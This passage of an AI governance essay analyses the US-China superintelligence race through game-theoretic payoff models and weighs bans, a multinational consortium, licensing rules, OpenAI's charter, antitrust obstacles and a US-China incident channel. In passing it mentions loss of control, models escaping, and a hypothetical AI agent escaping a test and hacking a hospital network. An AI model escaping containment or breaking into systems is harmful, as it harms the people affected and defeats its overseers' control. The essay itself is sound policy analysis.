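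This shows that the beliefs behind the race make it more dangerous. A trust dilemma also requires the danger to outweigh whatever a state would gain by building a superintelligence alone. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but that likelihood matters a great deal in their numerical example. The United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. So it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too, while the payoffs in the table require only 11%. Adding an independent 10% risk of an equally disastrous war would lower the requirement only from 90% to 81%.

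In this example, the United States also wants a superintelligence only for safety from China. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake might build one even if it were certain that China would not, and the two states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who expected to command the superintelligence personally and did not see power over fellow citizens as a drawback might do the same.

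### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assign a value to supremacy and calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before two states would both pause. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe does harm *C* to each state. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses to take full precautions is slower but causes no catastrophe.

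Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state prefers to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If its rival races, it still prefers to pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

*B* measures the benefit of speed. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*. The table applies these formulas to a winner-take-all race (*W* = 1) with *B* = 1.5, so the multiplier is about 4.5.

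| Outcome | States evenly matched | One state has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.0 |
| Either both race or both pause | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | *C* from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.7 |

Two evenly matched states are in a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and in a trust dilemma if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be human extinction will probably put that ratio well above 1.6, so the model gives Katzke and Futerman a good deal of support. When one state is far ahead, the state behind is the obstacle to an agreement, because it has little hope of winning unless it races. Making defeat more tolerable helps. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, evenly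 matched states enter the trust dilemma at a ratio of 0.8 instead of 1.6.

Even with a pause, however, one of the two states in this model still builds superintelligence, but does so safely. The model therefore describes an agreement to be careful rather than an agreement on how many systems to build. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that their race ends with the first superintelligence, whereas in reality the loser might go on to build a second.

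States will act on the danger their leaders perceive. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government AI safety institutes founded since. This is reasonable evidence about the views of scientists and the public, but weaker evidence about those of the few leaders who would have to sign an agreement. Neither the declaration nor the institutes required a state to give up a system it wanted.

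### Checking compliance

In a trust dilemma, inspections don't need to be perfect, because a state that thinks its rival is probably complying doesn't want to cheat. But inspections must not reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show an enemy where to strike. This trade-off is mildest when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden technology from permitted ones and when the economy and the army don't already depend on the forbidden technology.

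AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and because nobody can depend on a superintelligence that does not yet exist. States could also keep the computers that train the largest models apart from those that run military software, so that inspectors who visited the first would learn little about the second.

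The claim that a superintelligence project would stand out seemed more plausible in 2024 than it does now. OpenAI and Anthropic are developing their most powerful systems as successors to commercial products, so an inspector would have to distinguish a dangerous training run from one for the next version of a chatbot. Katzke and Futerman also concede that inspection will become harder if developers learn to spread training over many small sites or to train with far fewer chips.

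Their assumption of a rapid leap also means that verification may not deter cheating. Verification is supposed to work because the other state would detect a violation and resume its own project. But if a cheater needs only weeks to gain a decisive advantage, the other state may discover the violation too late to catch up. It would then have to attack, so the agreement would depend on force. Yudkowsky accepted this in a 2023 article, writing that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that violates a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman reply that if states understand how dangerous a race would be, the prospect of a conflict may be enough to keep them to the agreement.

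Additional parties also make it harder to be confident that everyone will comply. Suppose a state in the trust dilemma thinks each of its rivals has an independent 70% chance of complying, and that one violation is as bad as many. With five rivals, the chance that all comply is 17%, which is above the required 11%. With ten rivals it is 3%, and the state should race. An agreement is therefore easier to reach while only a few states have enough chips to build a superintelligence.

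### None, one or several

The strictest proposals would ban superintelligence for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Its polling found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable, according to Roussel and colleagues. Treaty drafts, including one from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would implement such a ban by limiting the computing power anyone may use for training. Governments would check compliance by tracking AI chips.

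Critics answer that other countries would continue development. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that shortly after the call for a prohibition, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. As algorithms improve, the signatories would also have to keep lowering the limit on computing power or restrict research, and researchers are much easier to hide than data centres.

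A joint project would allow one AGI. The best-known plan is for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would develop advanced AI on behalf of its member states, which would forbid everyone else to do so. This would require the same inspections as a ban, as well as rules about who commands the AGI, but states that expect to share the benefits would have less reason to fear losing them. The main objection is that success would create something close to a singleton, concentrating the risk in one project. The consortium's collapse could be just as serious a problem, since any member that left with a copy of the weights would immediately have its own AGI.

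Aschenbrenner and others would prefer a single national project, run by the United States or a coalition of democracies. It relies on a long lead, tight security and enough intelligence about foreign projects to know that the lead is real, and it needs no agreement with China at the outset. Katzke and Futerman object that China will keep pace if its spies get in, as Soviet spies did at the Manhattan Project, and will have more reason to attack if they don't. Extreme secrecy might also drive away talented researchers and would concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to bomb.

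The fourth possibility is to let several developers build AGIs under common rules. Amodei proposed one version in an essay of 30 November 2026, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants American law to require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. This would cover the unreleased models that may make up much of a developer's lead. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, adds that the government could block training or releases, and that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

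That waiting period would slow an intelligence explosion. If each model has to help build its successor, a company could complete at most four to six rounds of improvement a year. But three such waits would take six to nine months, about as long as the American lead over China, so the United States might lose its lead within three generations of models if Chinese developers did not follow the same rule.

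Altman and Brockman published a proposal within hours of Amodei's. They want shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and each developer would have to prove that its safeguards work before passing the next limit. They warn that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A limit on intelligence would address the danger directly, whereas computing power is only a rough guide to it. But intelligence would be very hard to measure, as the disagreement over GPT-6 Astra's test scores showed.

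David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argued that a company with a single family of models can afford audits, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. A law could address much of this objection by exempting models far less capable than the most advanced ones. The exemption would have to be narrow, though, because users can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

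### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project", which would reduce the number of competitors. It made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

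The promise formally remains in OpenAI's charter. When OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm in October 2025, it needed California's attorney general not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the new company will publish the charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice to the state before OpenAI's non-profit parent agrees to change the company's mission or give up control of the company, but it requires no such notice of a change to the charter.

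*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, omits the promise. It says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the company would no longer step aside. That may be too strong, because the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in August.

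It is hard to imagine OpenAI keeping its promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is closer to AGI and help it instead. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was closer and careful enough to deserve help, and its president has already welcomed the world to the AGI era. The promise suits a field with one clear leader, but the leading American developers are now nearly level. OpenAI would also have to agree with a competitor to stop competing, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements.

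### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei published the first part of his essay, in which he asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of development, and cooperation among governments. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours.

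By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally coordinating to slow AI down, which could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Competition officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. His precedent is a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. Mondaq notes that the statement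 does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, a model's capabilities or its release date. Laboratories therefore face much less legal risk if they share information about how a model escaped than if they agree to delay the next one.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Established companies could profit from an agreement that preserved their position, but that doesn't make the danger imaginary. A law would address both worries better than a private agreement, because Congress would set the limits and companies would not have to collude to observe them.

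The government has not offered one. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves with internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force and does not limit how fast they develop AI or how many of them may build an AGI. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

Ya Libnan reports that by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. More people were asking for both. Hassabis had endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, saw "no path forward without regulation". Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful models.

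Anthropic also acted alone again, postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company had raised its safety standards and did not yet meet them, and that this delay, unlike the pauses earlier in the year, did not follow an accident. Six weeks is most of the time a model typically holds the top place, so the delay could be costly for a company that had listed its shares on 19 November. But UA.News notes that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay. The postponement shows that a developer will accept some loss without an agreement, but it does not show how much loss a developer would accept.

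### Talks between the United States and China

An American law would not bind China, and the two governments have so far agreed only to talk. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also promised a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. China's foreign ministry kept using the term "artificial intelligence" but said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

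The announcement didn't say when the channel would open and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

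A warning channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it wouldn't limit the number of AGIs. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, China might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation would help if China believed it. Compulsory reporting would also give each government a better idea of what its own companies are doing, which it needs to know before it can promise another country that they will stop.

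Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard that close keeps racing unless it thinks a catastrophe would be extremely bad. The United States is not holding back either, since Trump does not want to share its lead.

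On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue with China on AI had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If both governments came to trust the same tests, they could use them to define the systems that a later treaty might forbid. In the remarks Sputnik reported, Bessent mentioned no limit on what either country may build.
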